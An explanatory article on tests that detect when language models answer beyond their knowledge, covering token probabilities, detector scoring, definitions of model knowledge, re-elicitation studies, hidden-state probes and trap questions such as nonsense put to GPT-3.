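# Tests that detect when a language model is answering beyond its knowledge

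## How a language model produces an answer, and how a detection test is scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or instruction, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they can answer questions well outside what they have learned just as fluently and confidently, and those answers are often false. A hallucination is a false answer given without any expressed doubt. Because readers can tell little from the wording, researchers have devised tests to detect when a model is answering beyond its knowledge. They ask trap questions about things that do not exist, ask the model for a confidence figure, compare repeated answers, or examine the model's internal activity. Researchers use these tests to locate the knowledge boundary,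 the line between what a given model can answer correctly on its own and what it cannot.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist little known outside his field. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

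### From question to date

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K, which may be part of the reason that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in it. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function, softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *i* has score *u*ᵢ, its probability is

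*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which are converted to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be very likely, and once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" should be too.

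How the program picks a token affects detection. If it always takes the most likely token, the same question gets the same answer every time. More often it samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At 10, the four words have almost equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays in three attempts are what sampling from a wide spread of dates would produce. With the temperature near zero, the model would have given the same date all three times, very likely still a wrong one, and would have looked more reliable.

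The scores come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token of real text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to favour the kind of answer people rate highly, and after that the parameters stay fixed.

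A language model stores a learned birthday only as a tendency of its parameters to give the right date a high probability after a suitable question, not as an entry in a list. Its training text stops at a date called the training cutoff, and the parameters hold nothing from after it. The practical limit can be earlier. The 2024 survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cites LLaMA2, a Meta model with a 2022 cutoff that tended to draw on data from years such as 2019.

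The model processes the question through a stack of layers to produce the scores. At each layer it computes, for every token in the text, a list of numbers called a hidden state. The layer takes the list from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens (a step called attention), runs a further calculation on each token separately, and adds the results to the list. In another chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write that models usually have 12 to 96 layers or more; the original model of this design, from 2017, used lists of 512 numbers. The model computes the scores for the next token directly from only the last layer's list for the latest token. By the time it prints "15", it has computed many thousands of numbers that don't appear in the answer.

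### Why a date comes out either way

Nothing in this procedure checks whether the model has learned the fact. Softmax assigns probabilities that always add up to 100%, and after a request for a day and a month, most of that probability goes to tokens that look like days and months, because that is what follows such requests in ordinary text. One date gets nearly all of the probability if the training text repeated the birthday often, while many dates share it if the birthday never appeared. In both cases the program draws a token, and the output is a date. An introductory guide, *Language Models* (2023), similarly distinguishes between contexts that are enough to bring up a learned fact, such as 1776 for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, and contexts that yield only a fluent continuation that happens to be false. Models can also produce "I don't know", since it is a string of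 tokens too, but the way developers train and grade them often discourages it.

The printed date doesn't show how the model's probability was spread across possible dates. Much of hallucination detection involves trying to recover that spread, or some trace of it.

How often will the procedure go wrong? Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), start from a trivial observation: a model that gives every string some probability will sometimes produce a false one. That leaves the rate open. Kalai and colleagues put a floor under it for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones and no reasoning leads from the name to the date. Let *s* be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With near certainty, a model fresh from pretraining then satisfies

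error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data. The second term is about half a percentage point, the third shrinks as *N* grows, and pretraining tends to make δ small. So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of things that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed.

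The result depends on idealised assumptions and applies only to models straight out of pretraining, so it doesn't necessarily hold for finished products. The same paper points out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed database and returned "I don't know" for everything else.

Many current models write at length before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that can produce a long internal chain of thought before replying. The model generates this text token by token, the same way it generates the answer. This helps a great deal on some tasks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is a model of this type that counts letters reliably. A chain of thought may also help a model recall a fact that is hard to retrieve, but it cannot supply a birthday that the training text never contained.

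A search tool can give a model facts that its parameters lack. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and their text is added to the model's input, which may then contain the right answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models from late 2025 on one set of questions to answer from parameters alone and another to answer with search. GPT-5 got 55.8% right on the first set and 77.7% on the second, while the smaller GPT-5 mini got 16.0% and 67.9%. All 15 models scored higher with search, but the two sets contain different questions, so the gap can't be attributed to search alone. Search mostly makes the knowledge boundary harder to study, because a wrong answer may come from a bad page or a misreading of a good one, and is then little evidence of what the parameters hold.

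### Scores, thresholds and labels

A test for hallucination is a detector, like a smoke alarm or a medical screen. It gives each answer a score, with higher scores for more suspect answers, and flags every answer that scores at or above a threshold. Each answer is also checked against the truth and labeled, and the label is used to determine whether the flag was right.

There is as much reason to doubt the labels as the scores, because a wrong label counts a detector's correct judgement as an error. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors on 17 sets of tasks, used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare each answer with reference answers and label it correct, a hallucination or an abstention (a refusal to answer, such as "I don't know"). It then dropped the abstentions, so the detectors were tested only on questions that a model answered. Reference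 answers can also be wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt a widely used set of short factual questions partly because some of its labels were incorrect.

Suppose a tester asks a model for the birthdays of ten people and, after each answer, for its confidence as a percentage. Each answer's suspicion score is 100 minus the stated confidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

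| Person | Stated confidence | Suspicion score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 2 | right |
| B | 96 | 4 | right |
| C | 94 | 6 | wrong |
| D | 92 | 8 | right |
| E | 90 | 10 | right |
| F | 80 | 20 | right |
| G | 75 | 25 | wrong |
| H | 70 | 30 | right |
| I | 65 | 35 | wrong |
| J | 60 | 40 | wrong |

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. With the threshold at 30, the detector flags H, I and J. These include two of the four wrong answers and one of the six right ones, so the hit rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is 17%. Lowering the threshold to 20 raises the hit rate to 75% and the false alarm rate to 33%. To catch C, a wrong date with a stated confidence of 94%, the tester has to lower the threshold to 6. The detector then flags eight of the ten answers, with a hit rate of 100%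 and a false alarm rate of 67%.

The usual summary score in this field is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the example, pairing each of the four wrong answers with each of the six right ones makes 24 pairs. J and I each outscore all six right answers, G outscores five, and C outscores two. That makes 19 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79. A tie would have counted as half a pair.

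AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but anyone using a detector still has to choose a threshold. An AUROC of 0.79 is respectable, but it doesn't show that the most confident error in the table is the last one the detector catches as the threshold is loosened.

Calibration is a different property, the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it rains about 70% of the time when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. In the table, the five most confident answers have an average confidence of 94%, but only four (80%) are correct. The other five average 70%, and only two (40%) are correct, so the model is overconfident in both groups. Subtracting 22 points from every confidence figure would lower the overall average to the true 60% without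 changing the AUROC, since the answers would stay in the same order. A model that stated 60% for all ten people would match its success rate exactly, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its confidence would not help identify the wrong dates.

Confidence can also mean the probabilities inside the model, which are fairly well calibrated after pretraining. If these probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the training penalty, so pretraining tends to remove the error. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

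### What the tester can see

Which tests are possible depends on what the tester can get out of the model. There are four main kinds of access:

- Text only. The tester types a question and reads the reply, as any user can. This is enough for trap questions and for asking the model how confident it is, and it works on every model.
- Token probabilities. The tester also sees how likely each token of the answer was. If "15" had a probability of 0.04, the birthday looks doubtful. A simple test of this kind combines the probabilities over the whole answer; another asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads off the probability of "false". According to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), commercial services commonly expose such probabilities.
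- Repeated samples. The tester puts the same question several times and measures how far the answers disagree. Li and colleagues drew five extra answers per question, so the cost climbs quickly. One such measure, semantic entropy, gauges how widely the answers differ in meaning. It often makes use of token probabilities, but *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) notes a version that simply counts answers and so needs only text.
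- Internal activity. The tester reads the hidden states, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from them whether an answer will be wrong. This generally requires a copy of the model on the tester's own machines. A detector of this kind is also often tied to one model design, one layer or even one saved version, as *Mycelium* (2026), a study of the whole field, observes.

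Papers usually call a method black-box if it uses the model's text, gray-box if it uses probabilities, and white-box if it uses internal activity. Any of these can be combined with repeated sampling. Outsiders can run tests based on text, probabilities or repeated sampling on many commercial models. For the strongest closed models, only the companies that own them and anyone they give access to can run tests that use internal activity.

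The evidence that deeper access to a model improves detection is mixed. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Li and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.70 for black-box methods, 0.68 for gray-box and 0.70 for white-box. The best white-box method scored 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best black-box method, but the worst white-box method scored only 0.56. Some of the questions came with a passage to read, so the results don't only reflect answers drawn from facts stored in the model's parameters.

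Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states improve a detector that already combines the question, the answer text, the token scores, the agreement among samples and other signals from the output. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 and 0.039 on two cybersecurity tasks. The first task left almost no room for improvement because the combined detector was already close to perfect. Even so, a probe's score on its own is a poor guide to how much a tester gains by using hidden states, since much of the information the probe detects may already be available from the output.

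## What it means for a model to know something

A correctness label records whether one answer to one question was right, but not whether the model lacked the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which well-known band had its first gig at a club called the Boardwalk (Oasis). A model that gets this wrong may have nothing about the gig in its parameters, or it may still answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played. Anyone who wants to locate a model's knowledge boundary has to decide whether a model in the second case knows the fact.

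*Beyond Questions* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on a practical definition of knowledge in language models. It adopts a behavioural definition, which judges what a model knows from its output. Most other working definitions are also behavioural, and differ mainly in how many ways of asking they allow and how often the model has to succeed. *Beyond Questions* also cites evidence that models encode information their answers don't reflect, and that they show different knowledge on benchmark questions than on ordinary requests.

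### Three boundaries and four types of knowledge

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* gives the most formal definition of knowledge. It treats a fact as an abstraction that many question-and-answer pairs can express. Let *Q* be all the pairs that express a given fact, and *Q̂* the subset that a tester tries. The model passes on a pair if *P*(*a* | *q*), the probability it assigns to the right answer *a* given question *q*, is above a threshold ε.

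The survey then draws three boundaries, each wider than the last. The outward boundary contains the facts for which the model passes on every pair the tester tried. The parametric boundary contains the facts for which the model would pass on at least one pair in *Q*, whether or not the tester finds that pair. The universal boundary contains everything that people know and can express as a question with an answer.

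The same ingredients give four types of knowledge (the examples here are illustrations, not the survey's own):

- Prompt-agnostic known knowledge: *P*(*a* | *q*) > ε for every pair in *Q̂*. Current models can name the capital of France in almost any wording.
- Prompt-sensitive known knowledge: *P*(*a* | *q*) > ε for at least one pair in *Q*, but *P*(*a* | *q*) < ε for at least one pair in *Q̂*. A model might name the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis, but fail to name Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk.
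- Model-specific unknown knowledge: *P*(*a* | *q*) < ε for every pair in *Q*, although people know the answer. Adam Kalai's birthday may be such a fact for DeepSeek-V3, though three wrong dates can't establish it.
- Model-agnostic unknown knowledge: *Q* is empty, because nobody knows the answer. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died is an example.

The last definition is hard to reconcile with the survey's own notation, which draws all four types from the set of things that people know. More importantly, the formulas cover different sets. A tester can confirm that a fact is prompt-agnostic by working through the finite list *Q̂*. To confirm that a fact is unknown to the model, the tester would have to try everything in *Q*, which is infinite, so no number of failures is proof, though a single success would refute the claim. According to the survey, most existing methods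 for finding the knowledge boundary try to identify the outward one.

### One fact, several verdicts

Suppose a model gives the right answer these probabilities for four ways of asking about the Oasis gig. The numbers are invented.

| Label | Way of asking | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | 0.72 |
| B | What was the venue of the first Oasis concert? | 0.55 |
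| C | Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | 0.20 |
| D | An encyclopedia passage about Oasis that stops just before the venue's name | 0.93 |

The tester's verdict depends on which of these the tester tries and where the threshold is.

| Tried | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | known however asked | known however asked | apparently unknown |
| A, B, C | known however asked | depends on the phrasing | apparently unknown |
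| A, B, C, D | known however asked | depends on the phrasing | depends on the phrasing |

The model is the same in all nine cells. At a threshold of 0.8, a tester who never thinks of D will report that the model lacks the fact, which is wrong by the survey's formula. So a claim that something is beyond a model's knowledge is incomplete unless it includes the threshold and the questions the tester allowed.

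Published results differ for the same reasons. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and scored the question by the share that were right, leaving out answers that a grader could not mark right or wrong. A model "encodes" a fact if the score exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that resemble its training text. One is D above, and the other puts a question after the same passage. The model "knows" the fact only if the score exceeds 0.5 on all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98%. Such models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without a chain of thought and 11–12% with one. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. The gap in recall was wider. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63% of the rare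 ones and 85% of the popular ones.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, using one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact, and collected eight answers per question. They labeled a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. Depending on the model and the language, 67–93% of the facts were labeled unknown. Aijaz and colleagues argue that the models lack these facts and aren't just failing to recall them, because none of the eight answers was right for 91–98% of the unknown facts.

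That argument is weaker than it looks, because eight draws from one wording show how much the answer varies by chance but not whether a different question would have worked. Aijaz and colleagues also never gave the models the source passage. They partly concede the point, writing that the gap is real for practical purposes whether the fact was never stored or can't be extracted. They used more obscure facts and mostly smaller models than Calderon and colleagues, in whose data size matters a lot. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion version 23%. The two sets of results are compatible, though their headline findings suggest very different reasons why models get facts wrong.

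### Asking the question again

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, turn the idea of different phrasings into a procedure, which they call a re-elicitation test. The tester takes a question that the model failed to answer correctly and asks it again, changing the wording, the instruction or the sampling settings, but adding no hints. The question then gets one of three labels:

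- Semantic illusion, if the model answers correctly under any of the conditions.
- Expressed uncertainty, if it never answers correctly but admits doubt under at least one condition.
- Confabulation, if it is wrong under every condition and never admits doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

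Kim and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI tools and combined them with three instructions (such as "Return a concise answer only") and five sampling settings, for 450 combinations. They also checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away. On average, a paraphrase barely raised the probability of the correct answer compared with the original question, both for questions the model could be brought to answer and for those it couldn't.

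Testing a model under more conditions can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a right answer already observed still counts. The measured rate of confabulation is therefore an upper bound on the share of facts that the model would not give correctly however it was asked. Kim and colleagues describe the labels as diagnostics, not intrinsic properties of the model.

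Kim and colleagues tested how many paraphrases are enough by drawing smaller samples from their pool of 30 and comparing the labels. With about ten paraphrases, the labels agreed with those from the full pool at a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels also held up fairly well when the sampling settings changed. Llama's answers were word for word the same only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

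This is useful evidence that the test is repeatable. What it establishes about knowledge is more limited, for three reasons.

The bar for "accessible" is very low. On the typical semantic illusion question, Gemma answered about five of 30 paraphrases correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%). Aijaz and colleagues would label a fact with so few right answers "unknown", although they calculate their percentage from repeats of one wording rather than from different wordings.

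The confabulation label also mixes lacking an answer with not admitting it. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with an added instruction inviting the model to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten paraphrases, the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, while expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share of questions that the models never answered correctly under any condition barely moved, from 38% to 36%. The instruction mostly let the models admit doubt and barely improved their access to facts.

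A kappa of 0.8 between results from ten and 30 paraphrases suggests that adding another 20 would change little, but the model might still answer correctly if the question were reversed or if it were given a passage from the source. Calderon and colleagues compared verbatim and natural wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference, but the direction of the question did matter. Their tests looked at whole sets of facts, so individual facts may still depend on wording, as they do in Kim and colleagues' data. The two groups can also disagree about a fact without either making a mistake, because Kim and colleagues don't allow added context. If a model completes a fact correctly in its original passage but gets it wrong everywhere else, Calderon and colleagues would call the fact encoded, while Kim and colleagues would call the answer a confabulation.

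### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Two years earlier, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used "confabulation" for something close to the reverse. They meant claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They designed semantic entropy to catch these errors and explicitly excluded cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data was wrong.

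Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion because the model can produce the right answer. The two papers differ even though Yarin Gal co-authored both. The two meanings overlap in one case.

| Behaviour | Farquhar and colleagues (2024) | Kim and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on some attempts, wrong on others | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer every time | confabulation | confabulation |
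| The same wrong answer every time | not a confabulation | confabulation |

DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai belong in the middle row, provided that no other wording would have produced the right date.

Other papers don't distinguish the two. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulated answers as arbitrary and inconsistent, as Farquhar and colleagues do, but also attributes them to insufficient knowledge, which is closer to Kim and colleagues' sense. The two differ because a model can be inconsistent about a fact it sometimes gets right, as in the sotorasib example.

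Lee, Hsu and Chen (2024), in *LLM Hallucination Reasoning with Zero-shot Knowledge Test*, call text "fabricated" if the model lacks the relevant knowledge and "misaligned" if it has the knowledge but departs from it, for instance because of random sampling. Their test needs no reference answer. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name inside the model and measure how much the probabilities of the following words change. If a model has learned that the pika, a small mammal, lives in rocky areas, noise on "pika" should disrupt that association, whereas noise on an invented animal, the "Snakadsau", should change little because the model has learned nothing about it. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method detected about 77% of the fabricated texts in a set of questions on various topics and 99% in a set of biographies.

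"Confabulation" is ambiguous unless the writer says whose definition is meant. Plainer terms avoid this problem. A missing-knowledge error is a confident wrong answer that no tested rephrasing corrects. A recall failure is a wrong answer to a question the model answers correctly when it is rephrased. Both are hallucinations if the model shows no doubt, and both labels hold only for the phrasings the tester tried.

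### Knowledge and certainty are separate

A model's certainty may not reflect whether it knows a fact. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by sorting errors on two axes, knowledge and certainty. Certainty here comes from the model's probabilities or the spread of its answers, not from how confident the wording sounds.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | certainty misalignment | hesitation |
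| Model lacks the knowledge | uninformed guess | informed hedging |

Simhi and colleagues tested three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They showed the model three solved examples and collected six answers to each question. They generated one answer by taking the most likely token at every step and the other five by random sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six were right, and as not knowing it if none were. The models got all six right on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the Natural Questions. The researchers set aside questions with one to five right answers, which made up at most 5.3% of the questions.

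They then looked for errors on the questions that each model had answered correctly six times out of six. They varied the prompt with instructions to be truthful, a hesitant persona, a story about a weak student named Bob, and ordinary requests for help. Depending on the model, the prompt and the question set, 4–14% of the previously correct answers became wrong. The instructions to be truthful caused about as many errors as most of the other changes. Llama, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

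Simhi and colleagues checked the knowledge labels with steering, a technique that changes a model's internal activity while it answers. They computed the average difference in activity between right and wrong answers and added it at 48 places in the model. Steering gives the model no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions the model had passed and 5–7% on questions it had failed six times.

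The gap supports the sorting on average, but it doesn't show that any single label is correct. Steering left about four fifths of the supposedly known answers wrong, and it corrected a few that the models supposedly didn't know. The models may have known those few but failed to produce them in six answers that all used the same format.

The study used three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely one, and semantic entropy. The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, 9–43% still counted as high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Chance doesn't seem to explain these errors, because the same ones tended to recur under different prompts. With Mistral on Natural Questions, using token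 probability as the measure, the high-certainty errors under two prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

A detector that flags only low certainty will miss false answers that a model gives with high certainty. Some of these occur because the model never learned the correct answer, and others occur even though the model answers correctly when the question is asked in another format. Changing the prompt may fix the second kind of error but is unlikely to help much with the first.

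### Right answers inside a model that answers wrongly

All these definitions rely on what the model writes. Another approach is to look for the right answer in the hidden states while the model is producing a wrong one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) did this with eight open models of one to eight billion parameters and 500 questions from PopQA, a question set about entities of varying popularity. It studied cases where the first token of the right answer wasn't the model's top prediction.

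The study examined the middle layers with three kinds of reader. The logit lens converts a middle layer's hidden state into token scores as if it came from the last layer. A tuned reader does the same after correcting for differences between layers. The third, a probe, is trained to pick out right answers. An answer counted as readable if its first token scored higher than those of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about someone's birthplace.

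| Reader | Share of failures with a readable right answer, across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned reader | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| Logit lens, tuned reader and trained probe all agree | 10–16% |

In every model, the real probe clearly beat a control probe trained on random labels. So some trace of the right answer is often present when the model writes a wrong one. But the readers often give different results for which answers are present. Roughly a third or more of these failures count as readable with the tuned reader, but at most 16% do if all three readers must find the answer. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating readability as a belief, and they always name the reader when they report it.

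They also edited the last layer's hidden state so that it supported the right first token as strongly as in a typical success. The right token then came first in 83–92% of the failures. This doesn't prove that the models knew the answers, because the edit itself uses the right answer. It even worked slightly better on unreadable answers than on readable ones. When the models went on writing, only 31–38% of the full answers were correct, since a name that starts with the right token can still turn out to be the wrong name.

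*Inside-Out* (2025) trained a classifier on a model's hidden states to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A behavioural test that repeated those questions in the same wording would have labeled all of the answers as unknown to the model.

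Results like these suggest that behavioural tests overstate how much is missing from the parameters. The size of the overstatement is hard to say because it depends on the method used to read out what the model knows. The tasks also differ, since the classifier judges an answer it is given, and recognising a right answer is usually easier than producing one.

### A lucky guess

Suppose a model has never encountered a person's birthday and guesses dates at random. If one right answer counts as knowing the birthday, the model is more likely to pass the more often the tester asks. The next table gives the chance that guessing passes under four rules, assuming independent guesses. The rules resemble those of Kim, Calderon, Aijaz and Simhi and their colleagues, in that order, reduced to a single question.

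| Rule for passing | Yes/no question | Birthday |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer in ten | 99.9% | 2.7% |
| More than half of eight | 36% | under one in a billion |
| At least 75% of eight | 14% | under one in a billion |
| Six out of six | 1.6% | under one in a billion |

The birthday guesser would succeed at least once 71% of the time across all 450 of Kim and colleagues' combinations. Real answers to one question are far from independent, so the true chance is lower. Still, if a rule requires only one success, a guesser is more likely to pass as the test tries more combinations. Right answers in Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions are much more frequent than blind guessing among 365 dates would produce. They are about as frequent as guessing among six to eight plausible options would produce, so luck could still explain them when a question has a short list of candidates (which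 ocean, which decade).

Requiring a high share of right answers removes most, but not all, of the risk of mistaking a guess for knowledge. A model that answers "1 January" whenever it doesn't know a birthday will be right about everyone born on that day, every time and in every wording of the question. Testers can detect this by asking about people born on other days and checking whether the model still answers "1 January".

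### A yes/no question

A model can answer a yes/no question correctly by chance, as the table shows, or because it habitually answers "yes". Such a model will confirm that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, but it will also confirm any other club. Testers can control for this habit by also asking about false alternatives.

Even a reliable "yes" shows less than a correct open answer, because the question supplies the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when it ran in reverse. But when the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. The models could recognise links that they often failed to produce. A yes/no question is best seen as a test of recognition, and it doesn't count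 as a rephrasing of the open question under Kim and colleagues' rule against hints.

### A fact that the model infers

A model that has learned that Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 and died in 1852 can work out that she was alive in 1840, even if it has never read that. This counts as knowledge under the survey's formulas, which depend only on the probability of the right answer. Calderon and colleagues count it separately, as "inference without encoding", and leave the chain of thought out of their encoding test so that facts the model works out aren't mistaken for facts it has stored.

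They treat this category as less reliable, because it covers educated guesses as well as sound deductions. For example, a model might infer someone's nationality from their surname and be right most of the time. The category was also fairly uncommon. A chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Some of these may be facts that the models had encoded but the encoding tasks missed. In Aijaz and colleagues' collection of facts, a chain of thought raised the share that Gemma 4 12B knew in Arabic only from 6.5% to 9.0%.

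Whether to accept a valid inference depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to avoid false answers has no reason to reject one, but someone who wants to find out what training stored in the parameters does have a reason. Detectors have difficulty separating sound deductions from guesses based on a surname because the two can look the same in the final answer.

### A false belief from the training data

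Suppose the training text repeats a popular misconception far more often than the truth, and the model learns to give the same false answer with high certainty however the question is worded. This isn't knowledge in the usual sense, because one can't know something false. The truth also counts as unknown to the model under the survey's formulas, because the right answer never reaches the threshold.

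But the model learned an answer and recalled it faithfully, so it isn't guessing either. Kim and colleagues put this kind of error in the same category as an invented birthday, and Simhi and colleagues' category of uninformed guesses includes both learned errors and confident fabrications. Farquhar and colleagues, however, exclude learned errors from what semantic entropy is meant to detect.

The distinction matters for testing because most signs of ignorance appear when the model has no settled answer: its samples differ, its probabilities are low, or its answer changes with the wording of the question. A model that has learned a falsehood may show none of these signs. Consistent samples don't identify a learned falsehood either, since a default guess like "1 January" can be just as consistent. If the training data is public, a researcher can search it for the false claim. Otherwise, a tester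 can learn that the model is wrong only by checking the answer against an outside source.

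## Questions with no true answer: nonsense, invented names and unread books

Checking every answer against an outside source is slow, and the source may be wrong. Trap questions avoid most of this work. If a tester asks a model to describe a bookshop that doesn't exist, no description can be true, so the tester can tell without looking anything up that a confident description is invented. Other trap questions ask about something real that the model can't have seen, such as a passage in a book that exists only on paper. These questions have true answers, but a model that answers them confidently is guessing, even if the guess is right.

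The tester still has to confirm beforehand that the bookshop doesn't exist, and a grader, usually another language model, has to decide whether each reply treats it as real. A confident description shows that the model guessed, but a refusal shows much less, because a model that refuses every question passes every test of this kind. The questions are also labelled "unanswerable" for all models alike, so they can't show whether a particular model recognises the gaps in its own knowledge.

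### Nonsense questions to GPT-3

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) put nonsense questions to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Asked who was president of the United States in 1700, it named William Penn, the founder of Pennsylvania. Lacker called answers like this last one good guesses in a sense, because the people GPT-3 named governed something connected with America at about the right time.

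Lacker began each session with a standard opening that OpenAI suggested, made up of five ordinary questions and their answers. None of the five was nonsense, so GPT-3 had no example of refusing a question. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied that GPT-3 was predicting what the AI in the conversation would say, whether or not it was right. He added an introduction about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples. GPT-3 then began to reject nonsense.

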